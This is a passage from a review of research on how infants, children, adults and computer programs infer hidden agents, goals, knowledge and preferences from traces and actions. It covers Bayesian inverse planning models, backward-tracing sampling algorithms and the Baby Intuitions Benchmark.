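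The infants, however, saw which ball went behind the screen, so they did not have to infer what caused the outcome. Their looking times show which outcomes they expected from that ball. Someone who finds a stack of blocks has to reason from the outcome to whoever or whatever produced it. Bayes' rule relates inferences from cause to outcome and from outcome to cause, but an infant who knows what balls usually do may still not think of a person on seeing a stack. The beanbag experiments come closer to testing whether infants infer a cause from an outcome, because the infants had never seen the thrower.

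Newman and Keil first studied children aged four to six. In Yale Scientific's *Through the Eyes of Children*, Newman describes stories about a boy's playroom. In one, wind blows through an open window, and in another, his sister comes in and reorganises his belongings. The children's answers fitted the prediction that people can make either order or disorder, while inanimate things make only disorder. But the children had great difficulty explaining why wind could not tidy a room, and mostly described the arrangement in front of them.

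*The Development of an Intuitive Understanding of Entropy* reports a larger study of 306 children between three and eleven, who answered direct questions about whether wind or throwing objects into the air could create order or disorder. Even four-year-olds were sensitive to the difference. Older children applied the principle more consistently and could use it to explain their answers.

### When gravity explains the order

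Two accounts could explain why people connect order with agents. Infants often watch adults fold laundry and put toys away, so they might learn to associate tidy things with people. Or they might reason about causes, and think of a person because nothing else in the situation could have produced the order. The predictions of the two accounts differ when a natural force can also produce order.

Schachner and Kim (2018), in *Entropy, order and agency*, tested these predictions with 60 adults. Participants saw an animated staircase that worked like a xylophone, with a different note on each of five steps. A curtain then covered the staircase, and they heard five notes. They judged whether an ordinary ball had rolled down the stairs or a cartoon character called Fred had been there.

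On one staircase, the notes went down in order from top to bottom, so a rolling ball would play a neat descending scale. The other had the same notes in a jumbled order, so a ball would play a jumble. Participants answered on a scale from −2, definitely the ball, to +2, definitely Fred. The averages were:

| What participants heard | Staircase with notes in order | Staircase with jumbled notes |
|---|---|---|
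| Descending scale | −0.72 | 1.07 |
| Jumbled notes | 1.20 | −0.43 |
| Ascending scale | 0.82 | 0.87 |

The same descending scale suggested Fred on one staircase and the ball on the other. On the staircase with its notes in order, the usual link between order and agents reversed, and a jumble suggested Fred because the ball could not have played it. This is an example of *explaining away*, in which evidence for one cause weakens once another cause can account for it.

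Schachner and Kim also tested whether order has an effect of its own. A ball on the orderly staircase could produce neither the ascending scale nor the jumble, but only the scale sounded orderly. If people associated order with agents, they should have favored Fred more strongly for the scale than for the jumble. On average, they favored Fred slightly less for the scale, though the difference was not statistically significant.

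The averages never came close to 2, even where the ball could not have played the notes. Participants favoured the right cause but were less certain than the set-up allowed. The experiment also made the task easy by demonstrating each staircase and naming both possible causes, whereas someone who finds a ring of mushrooms in a wood has to think of the natural explanation unaided. The researchers also excluded 24 people who failed questions about which steps played the highest and lowest notes.

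These results make it hard to explain adults' judgements by association alone. They leave open how infants make the connection, since a year of watching people tidy up would be enough to learn an association. Schachner and Kim point out that causal reasoning can also lead to false detections. A person who doesn't know how natural selection works may reasonably conclude that an eye had a designer.

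### Inferring what someone did

We can know that someone was there without knowing what they did. A finished object can reveal whether its maker copied somebody else. Two identical objects suggest copying, unless there is only one sensible way to make them, in which case people working independently would also produce identical objects.

Suppose two children each build a toy railway between the same two stations. If both tracks are straight, the children may not have copied, because a straight track is the easiest to build. If both tracks have the same unnecessary bend, copying is more likely. With a hundred equally roundabout tracks to choose from, two children choosing independently and at random would match only one time in a hundred. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner use a similar example and add that if an obstacle blocks the straight route, the bend becomes the efficient route and the match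 is again weak evidence of copying.

*Children use inverse planning to detect social transmission in design of artifacts* tested this reasoning with 52 children aged seven to nine. When two designs were identical, the children inferred copying less often if the designs were efficient. Similarity alone would not predict this difference, because the pairs were identical in both cases.

The children seem to have assumed that people save effort, as the twelve-month-olds did in the barrier experiments, but here they applied the assumption to objects they had not seen anyone make. The experiment tested only children aged seven and over, so it does not show that younger children would fail.

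### Seeing the attempt without the result

A trace shows a result without the action. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) showed eighteen-month-olds the reverse, an adult trying to do something and failing, so they never saw the intended result. In one task, the adult tried to pull apart a dumbbell-shaped toy, but a hand slipped off the end. If children only copied movements, their hands should also slip off when they were given the toy. Instead, children tended to carry out the intended act, which they had never seen.

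Comparison groups saw either the completed act or control demonstrations, which helped show how often children would perform the act without having seen the attempt. In a second experiment, children watched a mechanical device make the same movements as the adult, and they did not go on to complete the act. Meltzoff took this as evidence that children interpret a person's movements, but not a machine's, in terms of goals.

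*Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"* (Huang, Heyes and Charman, 2002) proposed that children could succeed without inferring an intention. A failed attempt draws attention to the toy and may reveal what it can do. It can also bring two objects close together, which suggests that one fits onto the other. The researchers therefore added two conditions, one emphasising what the objects could do and the other how close together they were.

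They also looked separately at the first thing each infant did. By this measure, infants who had seen the full demonstration produced more of the target acts. An infant who plays with a toy for twenty seconds has time to discover that it comes apart, so a correct first action is better evidence that the infant already had the outcome in mind.

The mechanical device condition partly addresses the objection, since it gave children much the same information about movement and position. But toddlers may pay less attention to a machine, or be less inclined to imitate it. Meltzoff's result is still good evidence that a failed attempt helps children find the intended outcome, but weaker evidence that they do so by thinking about what the adult wanted.

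### Inferring a preference from what someone left behind

A choice can reveal a preference if the observer knows what else was available. *The Child as Econometrician* describes an experiment by Kushnir, Xu and Wellman that varied only the alternatives. Children aged three and four saw a squirrel puppet look into a box of toys and take out five red discs. The box contained only red discs for some children, half red discs and half blue flowers for others, and 18% red discs and 82% blue flowers for the rest.

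The experimenter then put a red disc, a blue flower and a yellow cylinder in front of the child and asked for the one Squirrel liked. Each child did this twice, with different toys the second time, so a child guessing at random would choose the target 0.67 times on average. The last column of the table shows the probability of five discs in a row if Squirrel had taken toys at random from a large box.

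| Share of target toys in the box | Average number of target choices, out of 2 | Chance of five target toys at random |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.96 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.29 | 1 in 32 |
| 18% | 1.67 | About 1 in 5,300 |

If Squirrel always takes discs when it can, it is certain to take five discs in all three cases, so the last column also gives the strength of the evidence. Taking five discs favours a strong preference over random choice by 32 to 1 when half the toys are discs, and by about 5,300 to 1 when discs are rare. If the box holds only discs, taking five is not evidence for either explanation.

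Children's answers followed the same order. Because Squirrel took five discs in every condition, children could not have produced this pattern by remembering only what it took. *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* (2025) describes how Lucas and colleagues modelled such results. They drew on models of choice from econometrics, which applies statistical methods to economic data, and assumed that children use Bayes' rule to infer which preferences best explain Squirrel's choices.

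This experiment falls between the films and the traces. The children watched Squirrel take the toys, but the order of its movements was uninformative because every toy it took was a red disc. A photograph of the five discs would contain nearly all the relevant evidence, as long as it also showed the remaining toys and the child knew that Squirrel had looked into the box and could have taken the flowers.

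The child's choice among three toys also shows only which one the child thinks Squirrel likes best, not how much more Squirrel likes discs than flowers or what it would give up to get a disc.

### Inferring knowledge from open drawers

In *The Signature of All Things*, Pelz, Schulz and Jara-Ettinger (2020) showed pairs of pictures of a dresser to 35 children aged four to six. Different drawers were open in each picture, and no person was visible. The children had to decide which picture matched a description of someone who had been there. The person had either known exactly where an object was, known roughly where it was, had no idea, remembered where it was after first not knowing, or been playing rather than searching.

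The number of drawers left open can reveal whether a searcher knew where an object was. Suppose there are six drawers in a column, and the searcher leaves open each drawer they try and stops on finding the object. Someone who knows where it is opens one drawer, while someone with no idea is equally likely to open any number from one to six. One open drawer is therefore six times as likely if the searcher knew, and four open drawers mean the searcher did not know.

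Which drawers are open matters as well as how many. Suppose the top two are open. A person who knew only that the object was in one of two neighbouring drawers would have opened both half the time. There are five neighbouring pairs, so the chance of finding exactly the top two open is 1/2 × 1/5, or 1/10. A person who didn't know where the object was and opened drawers at random would leave exactly two open with probability 1/6. There are 15 possible pairs, so the chance that only the top two are open is 1/6 × 1/15, or 1/90. The evidence therefore favours rough knowledge over no knowledge by 9 to 1.

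But many people with no idea would start at the top and work down. Such a person leaves the top two drawers open with probability 1/6, which is more than 1/10, so the same picture is now slight evidence that the searcher had no idea. An observer has to reconstruct the search before inferring what the searcher knew, and a wrong assumption about how people search can reverse the conclusion.

According to the preprint of *The Signature of All Things*, children's answers showed a graded pattern that resembled the predictions of a computational model. The model extends inverse planning to cases where the observer must infer the behaviour itself from the state of the environment. This agreement does not show that children would be right about real searchers, since some people close drawers after searching them.

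The researchers also gave the children the possible explanations. A child who can match "had no idea where it was" to a row of open drawers might not think of that explanation when seeing open drawers at home.

### Whether the age gap comes from the methods

Infants seem to infer a hidden agent at seven to twelve months, while the children who inferred a searcher's knowledge from drawers were at least four years old. The tasks may explain this gap, rather than late development of the ability to explain a trace. The infants only had to look, whereas the older children had to follow a description, compare two pictures and choose.

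In research on children's understanding of order, the results can depend heavily on the method. *The Development of an Intuitive Understanding of Entropy* reports that earlier studies found children under about seven to nine had difficulty understanding the effects of randomising forces, and often predicted that scattered objects would return to their original arrangement. But four-year-olds gave sensible answers when researchers asked them directly what wind could do, and twelve-month-olds responded to a similar difference when Newman and colleagues measured looking times.

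Looking times may also overstate what infants understand. An infant can find a tidying ball odd without being able to use that expectation to explain a tidy room, and the four-to-six-year-olds who could not explain their answers about the wind may have had a similar difficulty. *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* compared looking times after an action with predictive eye movements during it, using a version of Woodward's experiment in which the agent passed behind a disc on its way to one of two objects. The two measures led to different conclusions about what infants expected.

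Differences in method don't fully explain why children succeed at different ages on different tasks. Two experiments both measured looking times, yet seven-month-olds inferred a hidden hand from a flying beanbag but showed no systematic response to blocks that a ball had tidied. The beanbag task requires only knowing that inert objects don't start moving by themselves, while the block task also requires some idea of which arrangements are unlikely to come about by accident.

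Inferring goals and knowledge, as older children do, requires still more. *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* cites evidence that children recognise by about 18 months that other people's preferences can differ from their own. Before then, a child might detect that someone had taken biscuits and still assume that this person shared the child's own tastes. To find out how much of the remaining gap is due to the methods, researchers could show one-year-olds the open drawers, reveal a person who had either known or not known where to look, and measure how long the infants looked in each case.

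## Adult judgements compared with inverse planning models

Unlike infants, adults can say how likely they think each goal is. Researchers can therefore compare these answers with the probabilities that an inverse planning model calculates from the same evidence. A close match suggests that people reason roughly as the model does.

### Judgements that change along a path

Baker and colleagues compared adult judgements with inverse planning models using films of a small circle moving through a maze. They told 16 participants that the circle was an intelligent alien on its way to one of three places, marked A, B and C. A and B were always in the upper and lower right corners, while C moved from maze to maze. A wall stood in the alien's way, sometimes with a gap in it. Each film paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was at that moment. Many of the 99 films were longer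 or shorter versions of the same journeys.

When the wall was solid, people rated A and B about equally until the alien had gone round it, because the shortest routes to both corners were nearly the same up to that point. One step towards either corner was then enough for people to decide between them. When the wall had a gap, people gave B a clearly lower rating while the alien was still going round, although it moved the same way as it had with the solid wall. An alien heading for B could have saved time by using the gap. If it turned towards B after all, people quickly switched to B.

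Baker and colleagues tested four models that make different assumptions about goals. The table shows the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average ratings, where 1 is a perfect match. The last two columns come from two further experiments.

| What the model assumes | Judging the goal as the path unfolds | Judging the goal at an earlier point | Predicting a new path |
|---|---|---|---|
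| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that may change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| One fixed goal, perhaps with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Only the last move matters | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The error-prone walker in the corridor illustrates why a changeable goal fits people's quick switches. Suppose an observer puts the odds at 81 to 1 in favour of box A, and the walker then takes a step that is nine times as likely if the goal is B. If goals never change, the odds are still 9 to 1 in favour of A. If there is a one in four chance that the walker picked a goal afresh before that step, the odds become about 1.4 to 1 in favour of B. An observer who considers only the last move puts them at 9 to 1 in favour of B. In the version of the model that best fitted people's ratings of the alien, the chance of a change was also one in four.

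The model with one fixed goal needed a β of 0.5 instead of 2 to fit the ratings, which implies a much more erratic alien.

The last-move rule matched people's judgements almost as well as the best model, because in most films the alien's latest move pointed to the same goal as its whole path. The two models differed mainly in the mazes with a gap, when the alien was past the wall and its latest step suited A and B equally well. If the alien had gone round the wall instead of through the gap, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the last-move rule gave them about equal probability.

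In the second experiment, another 16 people saw the longest version of each path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier, marked point. Their answers varied along the path. A model with a fixed goal cannot reproduce this because it gives the same answer for every point. People seem willing to conclude in retrospect that someone changed their mind. The task may have encouraged this, since participants were asked about separate moments and told that scientists were unsure how the aliens decided where to go.

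The third experiment tested whether people infer errands from detours. If someone walking home from work regularly goes a few streets out of the way at the same place, they probably have a reason to stop there. Twenty-three people saw up to four complete journeys by one alien and judged whether it would take a direct or an indirect route from a new starting point. They expected the indirect route if the earlier journeys had all bent towards the same spot for no visible reason, and the direct route if a wall explained the bend. Their confidence in the indirect route grew with each journey and was greater when the detour was longer.

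No single model did well on all three tasks, so people apparently use different ideas of what a goal is for different questions. Baker and colleagues regard this as a puzzle and suggest that a model with an extra level, which infers the kind of goal as well as the goal itself, might solve it.

### Movements that are their own goal

In all four models, a goal is a place. *Reasoning about ‘irrational’ actions* (Schachner and Carey, 2013) examines movements that lead nowhere, as in dancing. An animated character jumped, slid left and back, jumped, slid right and back, then went left and back again. Twenty-six people saw the character do this among coloured balls and boxes, so it appeared to be sorting the balls by colour. Another 102 saw the same movements in an empty space. Everyone in both groups said the actions were intentional.

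When asked what Tim intended, all 26 people who saw the balls said he was sorting them. Of the 102 who saw the empty space, 50 said he intended only to make those movements, for example to jump and roll around. Another 33 gave a purpose not shown in the film, such as catching something. A few said he was dancing, exercising or entertaining someone.

Schachner and Carey tested whether people describe the movements only because they have nothing else to say. They showed Tim's next move and asked whether people had expected it. Of the 43 people who had named only the movement as the goal, 36 expected him to keep alternating between left and right. Among those who saw the same film but gave an outside purpose, 15 of 26 expected this, which is no better than chance. In the group that saw the balls, the last ball was yellow and belonged on the left, so sorting it meant breaking the pattern. Only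 two of the 26 people in that group expected the pattern to continue.

In a second experiment, a mechanical object pushed Tim along the same path while he slept. None of 30 people said the movement was his goal, compared with 14 of 30 who saw him move by himself.

Schachner and Carey propose that people infer this kind of goal when a movement is clearly intentional but no outside goal explains it. Every movement fits some goal of this kind, so the general idea that someone wants to move predicts very little. They compare this to a computer that prints either even numbers or powers of two. If it prints 16 and 64, powers of two are the better explanation, although both numbers are even. Up to 100, there are 50 even numbers but only six powers of two (not counting 1), so this output is (50/6)², or about 69, times as likely if the computer is printing powers of two. In the same way, sorting is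 a much better explanation of Tim's movements when there are balls to sort.

In the empty space, Tim ends where he began, so a photograph taken after he finished would look the same as one taken before he started. With the balls, a final photograph would show yellow balls in the yellow box and a purple ball in the purple one, which is strong evidence of sorting. End states can therefore be good evidence of what people do to achieve a result, but reveal little about what they do for its own sake.

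### Inferring a goal from one pile of crumbs

Lopez-Brau and colleagues showed 40 people plans of 23 rooms with no agent in them. Each room was seven squares by seven, with possible goals in three corners and up to three doors. Some rooms had interior walls. A single pile of biscuit crumbs showed that someone had been there. The researchers told participants that this person was equally likely to have used any of the doors and had gone directly to one of the three corners. Participants used sliders to rate how likely each corner was to be the goal. If there was more than one door, they rated the doors too.

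The model calculates its answers much as in the corridor example, using the paths from each door to each corner and favouring short ones that pass through the crumbs. Its predictions correlated with people's average ratings at 0.94 overall, 0.95 for corners and 0.92 for doors. Lopez-Brau and colleagues fixed the model's settings before collecting any data, so they could not have adjusted them to fit the answers.

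The researchers designed the rooms so that shortcuts would often fail, such as choosing the corner nearest the crumbs or drawing a straight line from the door through the crumbs. They also trained a regression to predict people's judgements from surface features: the distances from the crumbs to the corners and doors, the number of doors, and combinations of these. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.49 with people's ratings.

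This makes it unlikely that people relied on distances alone, but the regression was a fairly weak alternative. It was trained on only 22 rooms at a time, and only on which corner people rated highest in each room, not on how much higher they rated it. A stronger alternative would be a rule that treats every corner with a direct route through the crumbs as equally likely. It would make the same predictions as the full model in many rooms, but different ones where several corners were possible and one was more likely.

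### Drawing the path and counting the people

If people answer by reconstructing what happened, they should also be able to draw the path the person took. Lopez-Brau and colleagues asked another 40 people to click on the squares that the person had walked through in each of the 23 rooms. The path had to start at a door, pass through the crumbs and end at one of the three corners.

On average, the drawn paths were about 17,000 times as probable under the model as under a random walk that never immediately reversed. Since almost any sensible route would be more probable under the model than under a random walk, this mainly shows that people expect others to walk fairly efficiently. However, people drew more inefficient paths than the model generated.

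The researchers counted how many of the second group's paths used each door and ended in each corner, and found a correlation of 0.89 with the ratings from the first experiment. The paths split roughly in line with those ratings. For example, if the first group thought one corner 60% likely and another 40% likely, about 24 of the 40 paths would end in the first corner. If everyone had drawn the single most likely path, all 40 would have ended there.

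Lopez-Brau and colleagues conclude that each person considers a range of possible paths and draws one at random, choosing more probable paths more often. But the result would look the same if each person drew the path they thought best and people disagreed about which that was. The task also required everyone to imagine a path, so it cannot show that the people who only moved sliders had imagined one.

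In a third experiment, 40 people saw 15 rooms, each with two piles of crumbs, and judged whether one person or two had been there. The corridor with two boxes illustrates the task. Crumbs in cells 2 and 7 must come from two people, because no direct route from either door to either box passes through both cells. Crumbs in cells 4 and 5 could come from one person or two, so an observer has to weigh the single paths that explain both piles against all the pairs of paths that do.

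Here the model's correlation with people's judgements fell to 0.76, compared with 0.19 for a regression on surface features. The estimate of 0.76 is imprecise because there were only 15 rooms (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.91). People and the model differed most in rooms where one answer was somewhat more likely than the other. The average squared difference was 0.053 in those rooms and about 0.02 in rooms that were clear or evenly balanced. This fits the researchers' explanation that people find it hard to compare so many possibilities precisely. People can see that a single path would explain both piles, but have more trouble judging how much more likely that is than two separate paths.

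### An algorithm that works backwards

Lopez-Brau and colleagues' program simulated people walking from a door to a corner and kept only the paths that passed through the crumbs, a method called *rejection sampling*. This is inefficient because most paths miss the crumbs. According to Chandra and colleagues, the program needed more than 300,000 simulated paths for each goal, even in such small rooms. People can hardly imagine 300,000 paths before answering, so if they do reconstruct events, they must have a more efficient method.

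Chandra and colleagues took their solution from computer graphics. Programs that draw a room often trace rays of light backwards from the camera until they reach a lamp, because most rays traced forwards from the lamps would never reach the camera. In goal inference, the observed state corresponds to the camera, and the places where the agent could have started to the lamps.

For each possible goal, the algorithm first simulates the agent continuing from the observed state to the goal. It then builds a past for the agent one step at a time, each time choosing a state the agent could have come from and favouring those from which someone with this goal would probably have made the move. A weighted coin toss determines whether to go back another step. Once the past is complete, the algorithm multiplies the probability of starting where the path begins by a correction factor and divides by the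 length of the whole path. It repeats this several times and averages the results.

The correction factor makes up for the shortcuts. For example, if each path has a one in ten chance of stopping at each step, only nine in ten continue. The algorithm divides the weight of each of those by 0.9, so that long pasts count as much as they should. It makes a similar correction for favouring the more plausible previous states.

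Tracing backwards can fail when possible starting places are rare. If a driver set out from one of the few red houses in a city, a path traced back from the car may never reach a red house. In such cases, the algorithm can also simulate journeys forwards from some red houses and store them. When a backward path meets a stored journey, the algorithm joins the two.

The researchers tested the algorithm on three kinds of scene:

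- **Grid:** An agent stands somewhere in a seven-by-seven room and wants one of three gems.
- **Keys:** Locked doors block the way to the gems, and the agent may need to collect a key first.
- **Blocks:** Someone was spelling a word with six lettered blocks when a fire alarm interrupted them. The observer sees only the blocks, and has to infer the word and which blocks the person touched.

Each experiment had 200 participants, according to the paper's appendix. In all three, people's judgements from a single picture correlated strongly with the algorithm's answers. In one picture, an agent that already has a pink key is next to a green key. Both people and the algorithm inferred that the agent's goal was the red gem, though the picture could also suggest that it was collecting both keys.

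Chandra and colleagues also measured how far the algorithm's answers were from fully calculated ones when it used only ten samples per goal. To stand in for the full calculation, they used their own algorithm with 1,000 samples. Their measure, *total variation distance*, is the amount of probability that would have to move between goals to make the two answers the same. It is 0 if the answers are identical and 1 if they assign probability to entirely different goals.

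| Scene | Rejection sampling, 10 samples | Backward tracing, 10 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, two possible entrances | 0.063 | 0.026 |
| Grid, agent may start anywhere | 0.159 | 0.054 |
| Keys, agent holds no key | 0.409 | 0.108 |
| Keys, agent holds the pink key | 0.388 | 0.157 |
| Keys, agent holds the green key | 0.381 | 0.119 |
| Blocks | 0.985 | 0.358 |

Backward tracing is more accurate in every row, but in the blocks task it still puts more than a third of the probability in the wrong place after ten samples. The paper's claim that the method is up to 30,000 times more efficient comes from dividing 300,000 samples by ten. The reduction in samples needed for a given accuracy can be much smaller. In the grid with two entrances, rejection sampling is fairly close after ten samples. If its error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, as is usual for such methods, about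 60 samples would match backward tracing with ten.

The errors also depend on the reference. When the researchers used 10,000 samples from rejection sampling as the reference instead, backward tracing's error on the keys task rose to between 0.31 and 0.41, still lower than rejection sampling's error of 0.46 to 0.67. For an agent holding no key, backward tracing's error rose from 0.108 to 0.410, so the two references must differ by at least 0.30 on average. Rejection sampling probably causes the difference, because few of its paths reach any particular state in these mazes. In a simpler four-by-four grid, where both methods used 25,000 samples, they agreed on every square.

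A method that needs so few samples is a more plausible account of human thinking, but people might still use a different one. Chandra and colleagues propose tracking eye movements to find out. They left out squares where an efficient agent would have no reason to be, because repeated questions about such squares confused participants. Their results therefore apply to pictures that make sense if the agent is efficient, and a photograph of someone who is lost may be harder to interpret.

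### Scenes that leave the goal open

High correlations in these experiments don't mean that people could usually tell where the agent was going. Lopez-Brau and colleagues deliberately designed rooms with different amounts of information about the goal:

| What the crumbs show | Rooms |
|---|---|
| One corner is almost certainly the goal | 6 |
| One corner is almost certainly not the goal, but the other two are possible | 6 |
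| One corner is more likely than the others | 6 |
| All three corners are equally likely | 5 |

The crumbs identify the goal in only about a quarter of the rooms. In one room, they show that the person used door 1 and was probably going to corner A or C, but they don't show which corner. In another, they point clearly to corner C but leave the door uncertain. People's ratings reflected this ambiguity, and much of their agreement with the model comes from rooms where both were uncertain.

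Even an observer who agreed perfectly with the model would therefore often be wrong about the goal. If the two remaining corners are equally likely in the second type of room, and the most likely corner has a 60% chance in the third, someone who always chose the most likely corner would be right in about 62% of the rooms.

The average ratings may hide differences between people. If half the participants are sure of A and the other half are sure of C, the averages are the same as if everyone thought the two equally likely, even though each participant is overconfident. A study of how well people recognise ambiguity would also need to report the spread of individual answers.

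### Whether the judgements are correct

Nobody actually walked through the rooms that contained crumbs, so there was no true goal to check participants' answers against. Participants also knew that there were only three possible goals and that the imagined person went directly to one of them. Someone who finds crumbs at home doesn't have a list of possible goals, and the person who dropped them may have wandered about.

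Accuracy is easier to measure in simulations, where the designer knows each agent's goal. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), the most accurate program ranked the true goal first in 14% of cases when given a tenth of the path, 36% when given half, 59% when given nine tenths and 56% when given the whole path. The maze and crumb experiments provide no such accuracy figures for people.

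For *A room with a cue*, Gosling and colleagues asked observers to rate the personalities of the occupants of real offices and bedrooms after seeing only the rooms. To check the accuracy of these ratings, they compared them with the occupants' ratings of themselves and with ratings by people who knew them. Different observers formed similar impressions of the same occupant, and these impressions were often accurate. The results varied slightly between traits and between offices and bedrooms.

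The researchers also recorded the rooms' physical features, so they could distinguish the clues observers used from the clues that were valid. For example, observers might all take a bare desk as a sign of an organised person when it is not.

The self-ratings and acquaintances' ratings are also imperfect standards. People may flatter themselves, and friends may have based part of their opinion on the same room. Inferring personality is also different from inferring a goal. A room full of maps may correctly suggest that its owner is adventurous without revealing where they went this morning. The study is good evidence that a static environment can reveal something true about a person, but it doesn't show that people can infer specific goals or the strength of preferences from one.

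Some people also arrange their rooms with visitors in mind. *Action understanding with presentational goals* extends inverse planning to agents who care what others believe about them. In its model, an agent gains from the usual results of its actions and also from changing an observer's beliefs about how it feels towards others. The same reasoning could apply to a bookcase, where an unread novel on display may be poor evidence that the owner likes it and better evidence that they want to seem well read.

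### Which hidden choice people ask to see

The observers in these experiments were given their evidence, but Hurwitz and Schachner, in *People use inverse planning to rationally seek social information from objects*, let people choose what to look at. Participants wanted to learn about a stranger who had picked one object from each of two sets. They could see both sets but not the stranger's choices, and judged which choice would be more informative about the stranger.

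In the first experiment, people preferred to see a choice from a larger set, or from a set of objects that differed in style rather than colour. In the second, they considered a choice more informative if every object in the set worked than if some did not.

A choice between two equally likely objects provides at most one bit of information about the person, while a choice among eight can provide up to three. But the extra objects add information only if the person could reasonably have chosen them. If seven of eight umbrellas are broken, taking the eighth reveals almost nothing about the person's taste. The participants seem to have understood this principle, which preschool children also used when Squirrel took toys from a box.

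Hurwitz and Schachner's results show that people have sensible ideas about which evidence would be useful, but someone may ask to see the most revealing choice and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

### The same scene as a still and as a film

Researchers could measure how much a film adds for human observers by showing one group the film and another group a single frame from it, then asking both the same question. Baker and colleagues' films don't provide this comparison because the alien left a trail to help participants remember its route, so even the last frame showed the whole path.

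Their last-move rule gives some idea of how people might judge goals from a photograph without the trail. It uses only the alien's position and latest movement, which is similar to the information in a photograph that shows which way someone is walking. The rule's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the judgements of people who had seen the whole path. This suggests that earlier movements made little difference in most of these mazes, although they mattered where the alien had ignored a gap. The evidence is indirect, because nobody judged the goal from such a photograph.

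Chandra and colleagues come closer by reusing a scene from earlier work by Baker and others. A hungry student can see a Korean food truck, but has to walk round a wall to see what is parked on the other side. In the earlier work, people watched the student's path and inferred what the student believed and wanted. Chandra and colleagues gave their algorithm only one moment, in which the student is beside the wall and moving south, towards the Korean truck. A Lebanese truck is parked on the other side. The algorithm infers that the student has already looked there, was hoping for Mexican food and is settling for Korean.

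If the student is moving north instead, the algorithm's inference is less certain. It assigns the highest probability to the explanation that the student dislikes Korean food and is going to see what else there is. But the student may already know about the Lebanese truck and prefer it, or wrongly expect a Mexican one. A film of the previous minute could help distinguish these explanations by showing whether the student had already looked behind the wall. The researchers did not ask people to judge these stills, so the example shows what one can infer in principle from a single moment and a direction of movement.

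Recent experiments with people have used either still images or animations. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026), participants saw still images of five blocks, some with a real person's hands on them. In one task, they saw a hand acting on the starting arrangement and judged which of two final arrangements the person wanted. In another, they saw the starting and final arrangements and judged which of two first actions the person had taken. In *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (2026), each participant watched ten animated interactions, chose each figure's goal from a list, and said whether the figures were friendly, neutral or adversarial.

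A direct comparison would need to give both groups the same background information, because expectations can affect even what people see in a still. In *You Still Intend to Move*, participants heard someone say "I'll take it" or "I'll leave it", then saw that person's hand near an object. The hand disappeared, and they touched the screen where they had last seen it. When the hand had not moved, they placed it nearer the object after "I'll take it" than after "I'll leave it".

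## Machine benchmarks for goal inference from video and from single images

Researchers compare computer programs using *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of problems. In some, the program predicts what will happen next in a video, and its prediction error serves as a measure of surprise, as looking time does for infants. In others, the program has to name the goal, as adults do in experiments.

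### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) turns several infant experiments into animations of simple shapes moving around a grid, seen from above. Each problem first gives the program eight familiarisation videos in which one shape, the agent, behaves consistently, for example by always going to the same one of two objects. A ninth video then ends in one of two ways, and an observer who understood the agent's behaviour should find one ending more surprising.

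| Test | Earlier videos | More surprising ending | Less surprising ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | The agent always goes to the same object, in roughly the same place | It goes to the other object, which is now in that place | It goes to the same object in its new place |
| Multiple agents | One agent always goes to the same object | That agent goes to the other object | A new agent goes to the other object |
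| Inaccessible goal | The agent always goes to the same object | It goes to the other object, though it could reach both | It goes to the other object because walls surround the first |
| Efficient action | The agent takes the shortest route round a wall | The wall is gone, but the agent still makes the detour | The wall is gone, and the agent goes straight to the object |
| Instrumental action | The agent uses a key to remove a barrier, then goes to the object | It fetches the key when no barrier is in the way | It goes straight to the object |

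The ending that should be more surprising usually looks more like the earlier videos. In the preference test, which copies Woodward's experiment with the two toys, the objects swap places before the ninth video. An agent that goes to the object it had not chosen before therefore follows its old path, and a program that predicts the same path again will incorrectly rate the other ending as more surprising.

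The program predicts each step of the ninth video as it plays. Its surprise score is its largest prediction error at any step. It gets the problem right if this score is higher for the more surprising ending, so random guessing would be right half the time.

Programs can first train on 28,000 simpler problems, none of which has a surprising ending. In one set, the agent chooses between two objects right beside it. In another, it crosses the grid to reach a single object. In the preference test, the agent crosses the grid to reach one of two objects, so a program has to combine what it learned from both sets to pass.

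Gandhi and colleagues tested three neural networks. One predicted the next frame of the video, and the other two predicted the agent's next movement. On the preference test, two scored 48% and the third scored 26%. A score so far below 50% shows that the third network had learned a wrong rule, which was to predict that the agent would return to the same place. The other two usually predicted that the agent would go to whichever object was closer.

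Variants of the instrumental test exposed another shortcut. The networks were right about 99% of the time when there was no barrier, but only 47% to 63% of the time in the variant that depended on whether the barrier enclosed the object. A network that always expects the agent to go straight to the object would produce this pattern without connecting the key to the barrier.

### Infants and networks on the same videos

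In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) showed videos from the benchmark to 11-month-olds over video calls. The first experiment used the preference and efficient-action tests, with 24 sessions per test. The second, with 58 infants, used the same two tests and four more, with 47 to 49 sessions per test. One of the four added tests showed an agent that had taken needless detours from the start.

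In both experiments, infants looked longer when the agent went to a different object and when it made a detour round a wall that was no longer there. The result for the different object was only just statistically significant each time. On the other four tests, infants showed no reliable difference in looking time.

The design of the tests may explain some of these failures. In the test with multiple agents, the new agent appears only in the ending that is supposed to be less surprising, and infants may have looked at it because it was new. They did tend to look longer at that ending. In the instrumental test, the key was unfamiliar, and infants had no chance to find out what it did. Infants in earlier experiments had understood tools that they already knew or had tried.

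Stojnić and colleagues conclude that infants expect efficient behaviour even from an agent that has been inefficient. The evidence is weak. Infants did not look reliably longer when the inefficient agent made another detour. The researchers argue that this result did not differ reliably from the result for the efficient agent either, but with so few infants, both comparisons could have missed a real difference.

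The researchers gave the same videos to the three kinds of neural network and compared each network's pattern of surprise across the six tests with the infants' pattern. The distance was 0.30 for the network that predicted frames, and 0.32 and 0.49 for the two that predicted movements. A hypothetical program that was never surprised would have been closer, at 0.14, partly because the infants reacted about equally to both endings in most of the tests.

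A high score on the benchmark therefore does not mean that a program closely matches infants, because a perfect score requires expectations in four tests where 11-month-olds showed no sign of them.
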